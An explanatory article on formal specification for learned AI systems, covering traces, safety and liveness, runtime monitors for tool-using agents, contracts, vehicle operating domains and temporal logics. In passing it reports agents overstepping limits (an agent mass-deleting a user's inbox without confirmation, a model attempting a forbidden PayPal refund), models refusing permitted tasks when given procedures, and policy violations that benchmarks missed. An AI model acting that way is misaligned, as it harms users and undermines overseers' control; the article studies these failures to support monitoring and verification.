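# Formal Specification of Desired Behavior for Learned and Open-Ended AI Systems

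## What a formal specification is and what it is used for

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a program can check whether a design, or the record of a single run, satisfies the specification. The practice comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with the mathematical specification, design and verification of systems, and engineers have long used it on circuits, device drivers and aircraft software. Applying it to AI systems is newer and harder. A network that recognizes pedestrians, or a language model that reads mail and acts on it, does things that no programmer wrote down, and much of what people want from such systems ("be helpful", "drive carefully") has no agreed exact form.

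### From a request to something a machine can check

A user might tell an AI assistant not to send an email before the user approves it. People often give AI agents (models that act through software tools) instructions like this, and the agents don't always follow them. In February 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported, an agent called OpenClaw began mass-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the software lost her instruction when it compressed a session history that had outgrown the model's working memory.

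A specification of the email rule would be kept outside the model, where compression can't alter it. But someone has to write it, and the English sentence leaves much unspecified.

Most of the text a language model produces has no effect on anything. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) therefore record what crosses the boundary between the model and its tools: the calls the agent makes, the results that come back, and the inputs it receives. For the email rule, the record must include at least every attempt to send and every approval. If the assistant can also send mail another way, such as by running a script, and the record misses that route, no formula written over the record can detect mail sent that way.

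A trace is the record of one run, listing its states or events in order. What counts as a step in a trace is a choice. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions, so "next" in their formulas means the agent's next action, whatever else happens in between.

Formulas about traces are built from predicates, which are basic yes-or-no statements about a state or event. The email rule needs two. Send(m) is true when the agent calls the mail tool with message m, which is easy to observe. Approve(m) is true when the user approves m, which is harder to pin down. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether a typed "looks good" counts or only a click on a button, how to treat "fine, but change the date", and what m refers to. If m is the draft's ID number, the assistant can obtain approval and then rewrite the text. If m is the exact text with its recipients, every later edit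 needs a fresh approval. Tying a predicate to something observable is called grounding, and it often takes more thought than writing the formula. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a shop's policy that its agent should confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The formal version requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the person identified. The English policy doesn't mention ownership, but without that condition a customer could identify himself truthfully and then read a stranger's order.

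Once the predicates are fixed, satisfaction can be defined exactly. A trace satisfies the email rule when, for every message m and every position i at which Send(m) is true, there is an earlier position j < i at which Approve(m) is true. (Temporal logic has operators that shorten such statements.) The trace "draft, approve, send" satisfies the rule. "Draft, send, approve" violates it because the approval comes after the send. "Approve, send, send" satisfies it, although the user may not want the message sent twice. A trace in which the assistant never sends anything also satisfies the rule. This is called vacuous satisfaction, because the rule's trigger never occurs. A whole system satisfies the rule when every trace it can produce does.

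### Safety and liveness

Requirements on traces come in two basic kinds, for which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that meet the requirement. (A program that halts repeats its last state forever.)

A property P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend to a trace in P. Formally, if σ ∉ P, then for some n, every continuation β gives σₙβ ∉ P, where σₙ is the first n states of σ. The email rule is a safety property because once an unapproved message has been sent, nothing that happens later can make the run satisfy the rule.

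A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has at least one continuation β with αβ ∈ P. "The assistant eventually sends every approved email" is a liveness property because, however long an approved email has been waiting, the assistant could still send it next.

A monitor, a program that checks a run against a specification, observes only a finite part of the run. That is enough to detect a safety violation, which occurs at an identifiable point. If the monitor checks a proposed action before it takes effect, it can also prevent the violation. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the specification caps refunds at $42, the agent proposes $50, and the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. Liveness violations have no such point. An assistant that still hasn't sent an email after thirty days has not broken a requirement that says only to send it "eventually".

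One way around this is to set a deadline. "Within ten minutes of approval" is a safety property, because a violation is certain once the ten minutes have passed. The other way is to judge the property when the run ends. Xiao and colleagues treat an agent's session as a finite trace, keep unmet obligations pending, remind the agent of them when the session is about to close, and count whatever is still undone as a failure. That verdict is correct, but it comes too late for the agent to act on it in that session.

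Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. "The assistant holds the message until the user approves it, and the user does approve it" combines a prohibition with a requirement that something eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all traces except those in P̄ but not in P. The traces in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P, and L is a liveness property. Any requirement therefore splits into a part that a monitor can check and a part that requires an argument about the program itself. If P is a pure liveness property, P̄ contains every trace, so there is nothing for a monitor to check.

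### The uses of a specification

Verification is the most demanding use because it concerns all possible runs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual set-up. A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a trace that violates Φ. For the email rule, S would describe the assistant and the mail program, and E would describe a user who may approve, edit or ignore drafts in any order. A counterexample might be a run in which the user approves a draft, the program saves a newer version under the same ID, and the old approval releases the new text. A "yes" applies only to the models, so the proof doesn't cover any route in the real mail program that S leaves out.

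Monitoring needs no model of the system, but it cannot establish a claim about all runs. Rozier's *Specification* gives examples of rules that monitors check on unmanned aircraft: the three altimeters should agree to within sensor noise, and a reading that shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity means a faulty sensor. Xiao and colleagues tested monitoring on language-model agents in SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Without the procedures, the model gemini-2.5-flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but correctly blocked only 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised correct blocking to 94% but cut completion to 64%, because the model refused too many permitted tasks. With a monitor, correct blocking was 98% and completion was 90%. The monitor grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three authors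 work. Its rules were compiled from the same procedures that define the benchmark's forbidden tasks, so a high blocking rate is roughly what a working monitor should get. The drop in completion under prompting is more informative.

In testing, engineers use the formula to check whether each run of the system meets the specification. They choose the inputs themselves or use a search program to look for an input that causes a violation, a technique called falsification. Passing these tests does not guarantee correct behavior on untried inputs. The same formula can also be used to check records of past runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final state of a database, and found that 97–99% of the runs that Claude 3.7 had passed broke a written policy rule. The rule was a minor one against addressing the user and calling a tool in the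 same turn, but it appeared in all three policies and the benchmark's scoring did not check it.

Synthesis algorithms construct a system that satisfies the formula, rather than checking an existing system as verification does. Roboticists have derived controllers this way. Synthesis can also reveal that a specification is unrealizable, meaning that no system can guarantee it. For example, some traces satisfy both "send no draft without approval" and "eventually send every draft", but no assistant can guarantee both, because the user may never approve.

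Training uses the specification as feedback to adjust the system toward runs that satisfy it. One advantage of a formal specification is that it can state a task briefly and directly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's task in one line of logic: keep revisiting both offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at some point. A reward or a set of demonstrations would express the same task far less directly. Training makes the robot more likely to satisfy the specification but doesn't guarantee it, so the trained robot must be verified separately.

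Specifications are easy to confuse with reward functions, prompts, and benchmark scores. A reward function assigns behavior a number that training tries to increase, but it does not by itself set a threshold for unacceptable behavior. A prompt is input text that the model may disregard. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to pay a refund into a PayPal account in violation of an explicit policy in its instructions. A benchmark score summarizes results on a chosen set of tasks, but it does not state a requirement or cover any run outside that set.

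### The right system, and the system built right

An assistant that never sends mail passes verification against the email rule, but nobody would want it. The fault lies in the specification, and validation is meant to find such faults. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, frames verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as the question "did I build the right system?"

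Only verification, which checks a program against its specification, lends itself to full automation. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that repeats, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Either reading can be specified exactly, and a program could provably satisfy it, but only the person who made the request can settle which one is right. Software can catch some cruder mistakes. Rozier recommends checking that a formula and its negation can each be true, since a rule that no trace satisfies, or that every trace satisfies, is almost certainly a slip. A formula can still pass such checks and specify the wrong behavior.

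Rozier claims that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in formal methods. In one study of an automated air traffic control design, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than 10. In a follow-up, people spent over 1,000 person-hours preparing 1,620 checks, which took about five minutes each to run on average. These figures support the claim only indirectly, because an hour of an engineer's time is not comparable with an hour of a computer's. The inputs also included models of the system as well as formulas, so the figures don't show how much of the time went into stating requirements.

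Formulas are hard to obtain. Synthesis might one day produce the model, but it needs a formula to start from. Tools that mine formulas from existing code recover what the code does, which helps little when the code is wrong or doesn't exist yet. Documents can fall short too. Rozier reports that some critical systems never had a formal set of requirements, and that in others a single sentence may mix how the system works, how it should behave and why it complies with the rules. Language models can now draft specifications with little effort, but Lahiri, writing a decade after Rozier, still finds specifications in short supply and considers validating them the main difficulty. Validation requires the attention of someone who knows what was wanted. That attention is now the scarce resource, and evidence that people misread formulas suggests it is less dependable than one might expect.

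### When the system is learned

Everything so far would also apply to a mail program written by hand. In a paper that first appeared in 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list five challenges that arise when a system learns: modeling the environment, writing the specification, modeling the learner, building engines that scale, and designing systems that are correct by construction.

Engineers verifying a conventional system, such as a C program or a circuit description, can usually say what each part is for. A trained network has no design document that assigns a job to each of its parts, and it is often unclear what such a document would contain even for the network as a whole. Seshia and colleagues consider the module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and ask what its specification could be. The labeled training images give the right answer only for those images.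 A color picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values, and no known formula over pixels picks out the ones that show a person. Text poses the same problem, as the many ways of saying "approved" suggest.

The environment is also open-ended. Verifiers usually handle an unknown environment by assuming it can do anything within stated limits, so that a proof covers every case. Seshia and colleagues point out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and that an environment model loose enough to be safe produces so many spurious failures that the results are useless. For example, if the model allows other drivers to do anything, some of them will always be able to cause a crash.

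Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behavior of the whole system rather than that of its learned part. "The car keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to write and doesn't mention a neural network. This approach works well for agents that act through tools, since software can observe a discrete event such as sending an email. For the car, much of the difficulty remains. Someone still has to connect "distance from any object" to a measurement, and on the road the car's estimate of that distance comes from the same perception system whose correctness nobody could define. The car also can't keep its distance from a cyclist who swerves into it. Seshia and colleagues allow for this by stating the design's assumptions about the environment in a form that the vehicle can check as it drives. A proof that the car meets the specification then covers only the situations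 in which those assumptions hold.

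## Stating where a system may operate and what each part must guarantee

The standard way to write down the assumptions behind a safety claim for an automated vehicle is to list the conditions in which the vehicle should be able to drive itself, such as on motorways in daylight without snow. Engineers call this list the vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's document defining the levels of driving automation. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces the 2018 wording of the definition to one that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016, which already covered road types, speed range, weather and time of day.

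### Turning a list of conditions into a test

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which BSI published as PAS 1883, gave the list of operating conditions a fixed structure. It sorts them into scenery (things that don't move, such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Each category divides further, and a developer who picks a broad entry must also comply with everything beneath it. Writing only "motorways" therefore covers motorways with and without active traffic management. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023; ISO 34503) sets requirements for a taxonomy of the same kind and for the format of an ODD, which Khastgir had left open.

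To check an entry by machine, someone has to turn it into a predicate. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph when it isn't raining and 40 mph when it is. With v for speed in mph, the formula is

(rain = 0 → v ≤ 70) ∧ (rain > 0 → v ≤ 40).

The formula is easy to write, but "rain" still has to be defined in terms of sensor readings. Suppose the team counts it as raining once a windshield sensor has averaged more than 0.5 mm/h over the past minute. If a shower of 6 mm/h starts suddenly, the average takes five seconds to cross that threshold, and a car going 70 mph covers about 150 meters in that time. A shorter averaging period would react sooner but might also make the car brake for spray from a truck.

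The example also shows why separate ranges aren't always enough. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), most published work represents an ODD as a space with one dimension per condition. If each dimension gets its own fixed range, the speed limit must be either 70 mph, which is too fast in rain, or 40 mph, which is needlessly slow on a dry day.

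OpenODD, a standard from the automotive association ASAM (2025), lets developers write such rules in machine-readable form. They can include or exclude conditions and store the result as a spreadsheet or in a text format such as YAML. The standard also covers the "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, so monitoring means checking whether those conditions fall within the permitted domain. Version 1.0.0, from April 2025, was still current in 2026. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in March 2026 a Volkswagen engineer described how the group's mobility business MOIA America was implementing the standard.

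### Whether the list is complete

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation. A taxonomy can remind developers of conditions they might forget, but it contains only what its writers thought of. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles let the manufacturer set the ODD. They also list seven conditions that the vehicle must recognize: precipitation, time of day, light, fog, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. The list omits how slippery the road is, though Khastgir's taxonomy has an entry for the road surface.

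In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the items that the original versions did not address. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer expanding into a new area may not need to change the ODD if the area falls within its existing bounds, but the proposal treats areas with different traffic laws or driving behavior separately. People may drive differently in two cities even if the weather and road types are the same.

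Neither regulation takes effect everywhere at once. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of Regulation 185 on July 30, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an effective date about a month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185. The Global Technical Regulation depends on national procedures. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country decides how much of it to adopt and may decline if it gives written reasons.

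### Noticing the exit and responding to it

Khastgir requires the vehicle to monitor its ODD conditions while driving but leaves the method outside the document's scope, and ISO leaves monitoring out too. Some conditions, such as location or time, are easy to check, but others need a trained model. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), for example, examines whether general-purpose vision-language models can recognize ODD elements in driving scenes without special training. A check that uses such a model is a learned predicate with its own errors. *Defining Operational Conditions* excludes neural detectors because a detector that decides whether the system is inside its ODD would need an ODD too.

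Even a perfect check of the listed conditions can miss a problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the model of it that developers use to build the system. That model is an approximation, so parts of the ODD lie outside it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that find the runway by camera, notes that limits on weather or altitude don't always match the limits of the network's training data. An approach in clear daylight might meet every listed condition and still involve a kind of runway missing from that data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases by looking for inputs unlike the training data.

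*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through the whole sequence for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. To argue that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, the developer must show that the truck classifies the conditions correctly, recognizes from them that it has left, and then carries out the right maneuver. One measure the paper proposes for the first step is how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. If heavy snow fell during 2% of driving hours and the truck missed it in 5% of those hours, the truck would spend one hour in every thousand outside its ODD without detecting it. An average accuracy figure for all weather would hide this problem because most driving hours have no snow.

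The European rules require the vehicle to anticipate exits from its ODD and to perform a minimal risk maneuver when it detects that it has reached the boundary. It slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and warns its passengers and other road users. Khastgir allows other responses, such as continuing in a degraded mode or asking a standby human driver, if there is one, to take over. Stopping isn't automatically safe. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which both the timing of the maneuver and the way the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault.

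### Contracts between components

An operational design domain (ODD) states assumptions for the whole vehicle. Its components also depend on assumptions, often about each other. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds. Both are sets of traces. A component with possible traces M meets the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G. If A fails, the component can do anything without violating the contract. The ODD is the environmental part of A in the vehicle's contract. A contract can also describe a software tool that works only when some precondition holds.

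Take a car with two components. Its perception system assumes that visibility is at least 100 meters and guarantees to detect every stationary obstacle in the car's lane at a distance of at least 60 meters. Its planner assumes that it gets this 60 meters' notice and guarantees to stop the car in time. (An obstacle that is itself moving calls for a following-distance rule instead.) The planner takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so from a speed of v meters per second the car needs

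d = 0.5v + v²/10

meters to stop. At 20 m/s that is 10 + 40 = 50 meters, which is short enough. At 25 m/s it is 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 meters, and the car hits the obstacle. Setting d to 60 gives a top speed of about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. The planner's guarantee must therefore include staying below that speed.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) sets out the general algebra of such pairs. The algebra is simplest when each guarantee G already includes every trace on which its assumption A fails, since the component is free to do anything there. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker, that is, when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. A component that meets the new contract can then replace one built to the original without anyone rechecking the rest of the car. A new detector that reaches 70 meters whenever visibility is at least 80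 meters can replace the old one. A detector that reaches 90 meters but needs 200 meters of visibility can't, although it is better on clear days, because it guarantees nothing in light haze.

Composition gives the contract of two components working together:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ means all traces outside a set. The combined guarantee is that both components keep theirs. The second part of A covers traces on which a component breaks its own guarantee, for which the surroundings aren't to blame. The practical effect is that one component can satisfy another's assumption. In the car, perception supplies the 60 meters' notice that the planner needs, so the only assumption left for the outside world to satisfy is the 100 meters of visibility.

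These results are only as reliable as the guarantees they assume. A trained detector's guarantee to detect "every stationary obstacle at 60 meters" is a summary of test results, so contracts for image-based components need more careful wording. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such contracts document what developers expect of a learned component and aren't formal guarantees by themselves. They would allow the contracts to state probabilities or ranges instead of a yes or no.

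### When fog breaks the assumption

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s when fog cuts visibility to 50 meters, and the detector doesn't pick up a stalled vehicle until it is 30 meters away. The car covers 10 meters before it starts to brake and has 20 meters left, so it hits the vehicle at about 14 m/s. The perception contract assumes 100 meters of visibility, and the planner's contract assumes 60 meters' notice. Neither assumption was met, so both contracts hold vacuously, as does the contract for the whole car.

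Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on its output as usual. A planner that receives "unknown" can then slow down, whereas it would keep going if it received "no obstacle". A second contract can set the reduced speed. If tests support detection at 30 meters whenever visibility is at least 50 meters, the same stopping formula gives a top speed of 15 m/s.

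Slowing from 22 to 15 m/s at 4 m/s² takes nearly two seconds and about 32 meters, and stopping completely takes about 60 meters. If the car begins to slow only when visibility drops below 100 meters, it may travel those 32 meters too fast for what it can see. It needs to start slowing earlier, while the first contract still applies, which is a good reason for the European requirement to anticipate exits.

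### Assumptions that depend on each other

Composition lets components satisfy each other's assumptions, but if two guarantees depend only on each other, neither condition is certain to hold. Suppose that, because of motion blur, the detector guarantees a range of 60 meters only if the car stays below 22 m/s, and the planner guarantees to stay below 22 m/s only if the detector has that range. The car could then travel at 30 m/s with a detector that sees nothing in time, and neither component would have broken its contract. The composition formula accounts for this by keeping the assumption that at least one of the two conditions holds, which something outside the two components must ensure.

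For safety properties, induction over time can justify circular guarantees. Suppose the car starts from rest with a working detector, and each component guarantees that if the other has worked up to some step, it will itself work through the next one. Then neither can be the first to fail, so by induction neither ever does. The argument doesn't carry over to liveness properties. If two cars meet at a junction and each guarantees to go eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees.

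### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to this approach is that a list of assumptions about an open world will always be incomplete. The assumptions in the car example, for instance, don't cover ice. On ice the car might brake at only 2 m/s², and it would then need 110 meters to stop from 20 m/s. It would hit the obstacle even if visibility were perfect and the detector reported the obstacle at 60 meters, as guaranteed.

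The contract helps locate the fault, but only after the collision. The planner's assumption held, because it got its 60 meters' notice, but its guarantee failed. The fault therefore lies with whoever promised that the car would stop and attached no condition about the road. To fix this, either the planner must allow for ice or "the road has enough grip" must become an assumption, which the vehicle then has to monitor. Using contracts to assign fault also gives suppliers a reason to add assumptions, since each one is another case in which they can't be at fault. The engineers who put the car together have to resist this by asking, for each assumption, which component or which part of the ODD will make it true.

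Assigning responsibility also requires evidence of the conditions at the time. The European rules list 17 kinds of event that the vehicle must record, including collisions, system failures and the start of a minimal risk maneuver. The list has no separate item for leaving the ODD. If the car never detected the fog and so never began the maneuver, investigators might have to get the visibility from a nearby weather station.

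## Writing requirements about the order of events

The email rule's definition compares positions in a trace, but formulas like this become hard to read once a requirement involves several events. Temporal logic replaces the position variables with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted it from the logic of tenses for use in computer science. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which have no final result to check because they aren't supposed to halt.

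### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a run as one infinite sequence of positions 0, 1, 2, .... A formula is true or false at each position, and a run satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 0. Pnueli's logic had only "always" and "eventually". Later logics added "next" and "until", as Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) recounts. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls LTL the de facto standard for systems that keep reacting to their surroundings.

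| Formula | Read as | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at i + 1 |
| G p | always p | p is true at i and at every later position |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at i or at some later position |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some j ≥ i, and p is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true, or G p is true |

### Four requirements, translated

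"The assistant never deletes mail" is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. The condition is ¬delete, so the formula is G ¬delete.

"Every request is answered" is a response requirement, written G(request → F answer). F answer means that an answer comes now or later, and request → F answer requires this only when there is a request. G means "always". Without it, the formula would concern only position 0. A single answer can satisfy the formula for several requests, since the trace "request, request, answer" has an answer after each of them. If every request needs its own answer, the predicates must identify which request an answer belongs to.

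"No sending before approval" is a precedence requirement. The obvious attempt, ¬send U approve, also requires an approval to come eventually, which only the user controls. Weak until removes that demand: ¬send W approve. This formula stops restricting anything after the first approval, so the assistant could then send a hundred messages. To require a fresh approval each time, the ban has to restart after every send:

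(¬send W approve) ∧ G(send → X(¬send W approve)).

Without the X, the new ban would already apply at the step where the assistant sends.

"The assistant keeps checking for a stop message" is a recurrence requirement, written GF check. For every step, a check must happen at that step or later, so there are infinitely many checks, but the gaps between them can grow without limit. Swapping the operators gives FG check, which requires the assistant to check at every step from some point on.

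A formula is easier to evaluate from the inside out. Suppose the assistant answers one request, receives another and then does nothing forever.

| Position | Event | F answer | request → F answer | G(request → F answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | true | true | false |
| 1 | none | true | true | false |
| 2 | answer | true | true | false |
| 3 | request | false | false | false |
| 4 onward | none | false | true | true |

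The implication fails only at position 3, but that makes the "always" formula false there and at every earlier position, so the trace violates the requirement. From position 4 on, the formula is true because no more requests arrive, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction.

### What people write in practice

Longer requirements quickly become unreadable. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The LTL formula for this requirement contains five nested "until" operators. The paper instead proposes a catalog of patterns, from which a user picks a pattern, such as "response", and a scope, such as the whole run or the stretch between two events, and then fills in a ready-made formula.

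To find out how much such a catalog would cover, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including work on communication protocols, avionics and databases. They matched 511 of them, or 92%, to one of their patterns. Response was the most common pattern, with 245 specifications, followed by universality (something always holds) with 119 and absence (something never happens) with 85. Precedence had 26. About four in five specifications applied to the whole run.

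The 92% figure somewhat overstates how well the patterns fit. The researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, 139 of them after the pattern system existed, and all 139 matched a pattern. The researchers also counted a faulty formula as a match if its intent was clear and fit a pattern. About ten specifications in the collection were clearly wrong. The survey is still good evidence that a few forms cover most of what people wanted to check in conventional systems. It didn't test whether patterns help people write correct formulas, which Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge would take experiments with human subjects.

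### Requirements about possible futures

LTL describes what happens in each run, so it can't express that something remains possible. Computation tree logic, or CTL, is evaluated at the states of a model, each of which can have several possible futures. Every temporal operator in CTL is paired with a quantifier, either A for all of those futures or E for at least one. "A reset is always reachable" is written AG EF reset, meaning that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a reset.

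No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF reset. To see why, compare two systems. The first has a working state in which it can either stay or move to a reset state. The second has only the working state and stays there forever. The first system satisfies AG EF reset and the second doesn't. If an LTL formula were equivalent to AG EF reset, every trace of the first system would satisfy it, including the trace in which the system keeps working and never resets. That is also the second system's only trace, so the second system would satisfy the LTL formula even though it doesn't satisfy AG EF reset.

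Conversely, LTL can express FG p, "eventually always p", and CTL can't. Consider a device that starts on a main connection that may fail. If it fails, the device is offline for one step and then moves to a backup that never fails. In every run the device is connected from some point on, so FG connected holds. The closest CTL formula is AF AG connected, which requires every run to reach a state from which no future contains a disconnection. A run that stays on the main connection forever never reaches such a state, because the connection could still fail at every step. The formula is therefore false, because CTL requires a new quantifier before "always", and here that quantifier covers all possible futures instead of only the rest of the same run. This example rules out only the obvious translation, and the proof that no other CTL formula works is longer.

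The choice between LTL and CTL rarely matters for the common patterns, which Dwyer and colleagues provide in both logics. For a learned system, it matters when the requirement is about what is possible, such as "an operator can always shut the agent down". Monitoring, testing and training all use individual runs, and a thousand runs in which nobody tried to shut the agent down are little evidence of whether it was possible. Checking the CTL formula requires a model of every transition the system could make, which is hard to obtain for a trained network. Engineers can instead use the LTL formula G(stop → F halted), which requires the agent to halt eventually whenever stop is pressed, and test it by pressing stop at many different moments. The LTL formula is also more useful if the agent's own choices are part of the model, because the CTL formula EF reset holds as long as the agent could choose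 to reset, even if it never does.

### Runs that end

An agent's session usually ends, but standard LTL is defined on infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) examines the same formulas on finite traces, a version called LTLf. "Always" then means until the end of the trace, and "eventually" means by the end of the trace. The response formula still makes sense, requiring the agent to have answered every request by the end of the session.

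The recurrence formula GF check, which requires that at every step a check happens now or later, changes meaning on a finite trace. At the last position, "now or later" can only mean now, so the formula is true exactly when the last step is a check. An agent could satisfy it by ignoring stop messages for an hour and then checking once at the last step. FG check, which requires every step from some point on to be a check, is true under the same condition. For a session, the requirement needs a bound, such as a check in every ten steps. The finite-trace meaning is sometimes useful, however. In an example from *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022), the last position serves as a deadline by which reviewers must have evaluated all their submissions.

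The "next" operator can also cause a problem. In LTLf, X p is false at the last position whatever p is, because there is no next position. The fresh-approval formula therefore rejects the compliant session "approve, send", since the send is the last event and X(¬send W approve) is false there. Repeating the final state forever, as for a program that halts, doesn't help because it adds endless unapproved sends. Replacing X(¬send W approve) with Last ∨ X(¬send W approve) gives the intended rule, where Last is defined as ¬X true and is true only at the final position.

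LTLf also can't express some regular patterns, such as "the agent saves its work at every second step, and may or may not save in between". De Giacomo and Vardi cover these by adding regular expressions to the logic, which gives LDLf. LDLf can express any pattern that a finite automaton can recognize, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

### From a formula to a monitor

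A monitor can keep track of what the formula still requires instead of rereading the whole trace at every step. For ¬send W approve, there are three cases at each event. If the user approves, nothing more is required. If the assistant sends without approval, the formula is permanently violated. Otherwise, the same formula applies to the rest of the trace. These cases give an automaton with three states: waiting, approved and violated. The response formula needs only two states, "no answer pending" and "answer pending", and a finite session satisfies the formula if it ends with no answer pending.

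An infinite trace has no final state, so the automaton accepts a run according to which states the run visits infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues show a three-state automaton for the office-visiting part of their robot's task. It returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both offices. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this general kind, although some automata have no equivalent LTL formula.

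The automata can become very large. The requirement "the tenth step from the end was an approval" is short, but the session could end at any step, so the monitor has to track which of the last ten steps were approvals. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The worst case is much larger. De Giacomo and Vardi first translate a formula into an alternating automaton, which can follow several obligations at once and whose number of states grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Converting it to an ordinary nondeterministic automaton can increase the number of states exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state, can do so again. Five states could become 2⁵ = 32 and then 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

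A monitor can often avoid this by constructing states only as the run reaches them. Avoiding it is harder in synthesis, which must account for everything the environment might do. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, solve synthesis as a game on the deterministic automaton and show that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

Formulas about the past need fewer states to check. For example, "the user has approved at some point" is true now if the user approves now or if it was already true one step ago, so one stored bit is enough to keep track of it. With one bit for each part, a formula with n parts needs at most about 2ⁿ states. Sapienza University of Rome's *Linear Time Logic in Finite Traces* describes this as an exponential reduction compared with LTLf.

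### A past-time logic for systems with neural networks

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, build their language on past-time operators. The main ones are ⊖ φ, "φ was true at the previous step", and φ S ψ, "φ has been true since ψ was". A formula's truth at a given step depends only on what has already happened, so later events can't change it. The whole specification must hold at every step, which restricts it to safety properties. The language also has variables, quantifiers and arithmetic. With these, the fresh-approval rule applies to each message separately:

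∀m (Send(m) → ⊖(¬Send(m) S Approve(m))).

It has the same form as Bensalem and colleagues' example requirement that a program close each file only once after opening it. It also works without Last when the send is the last event.

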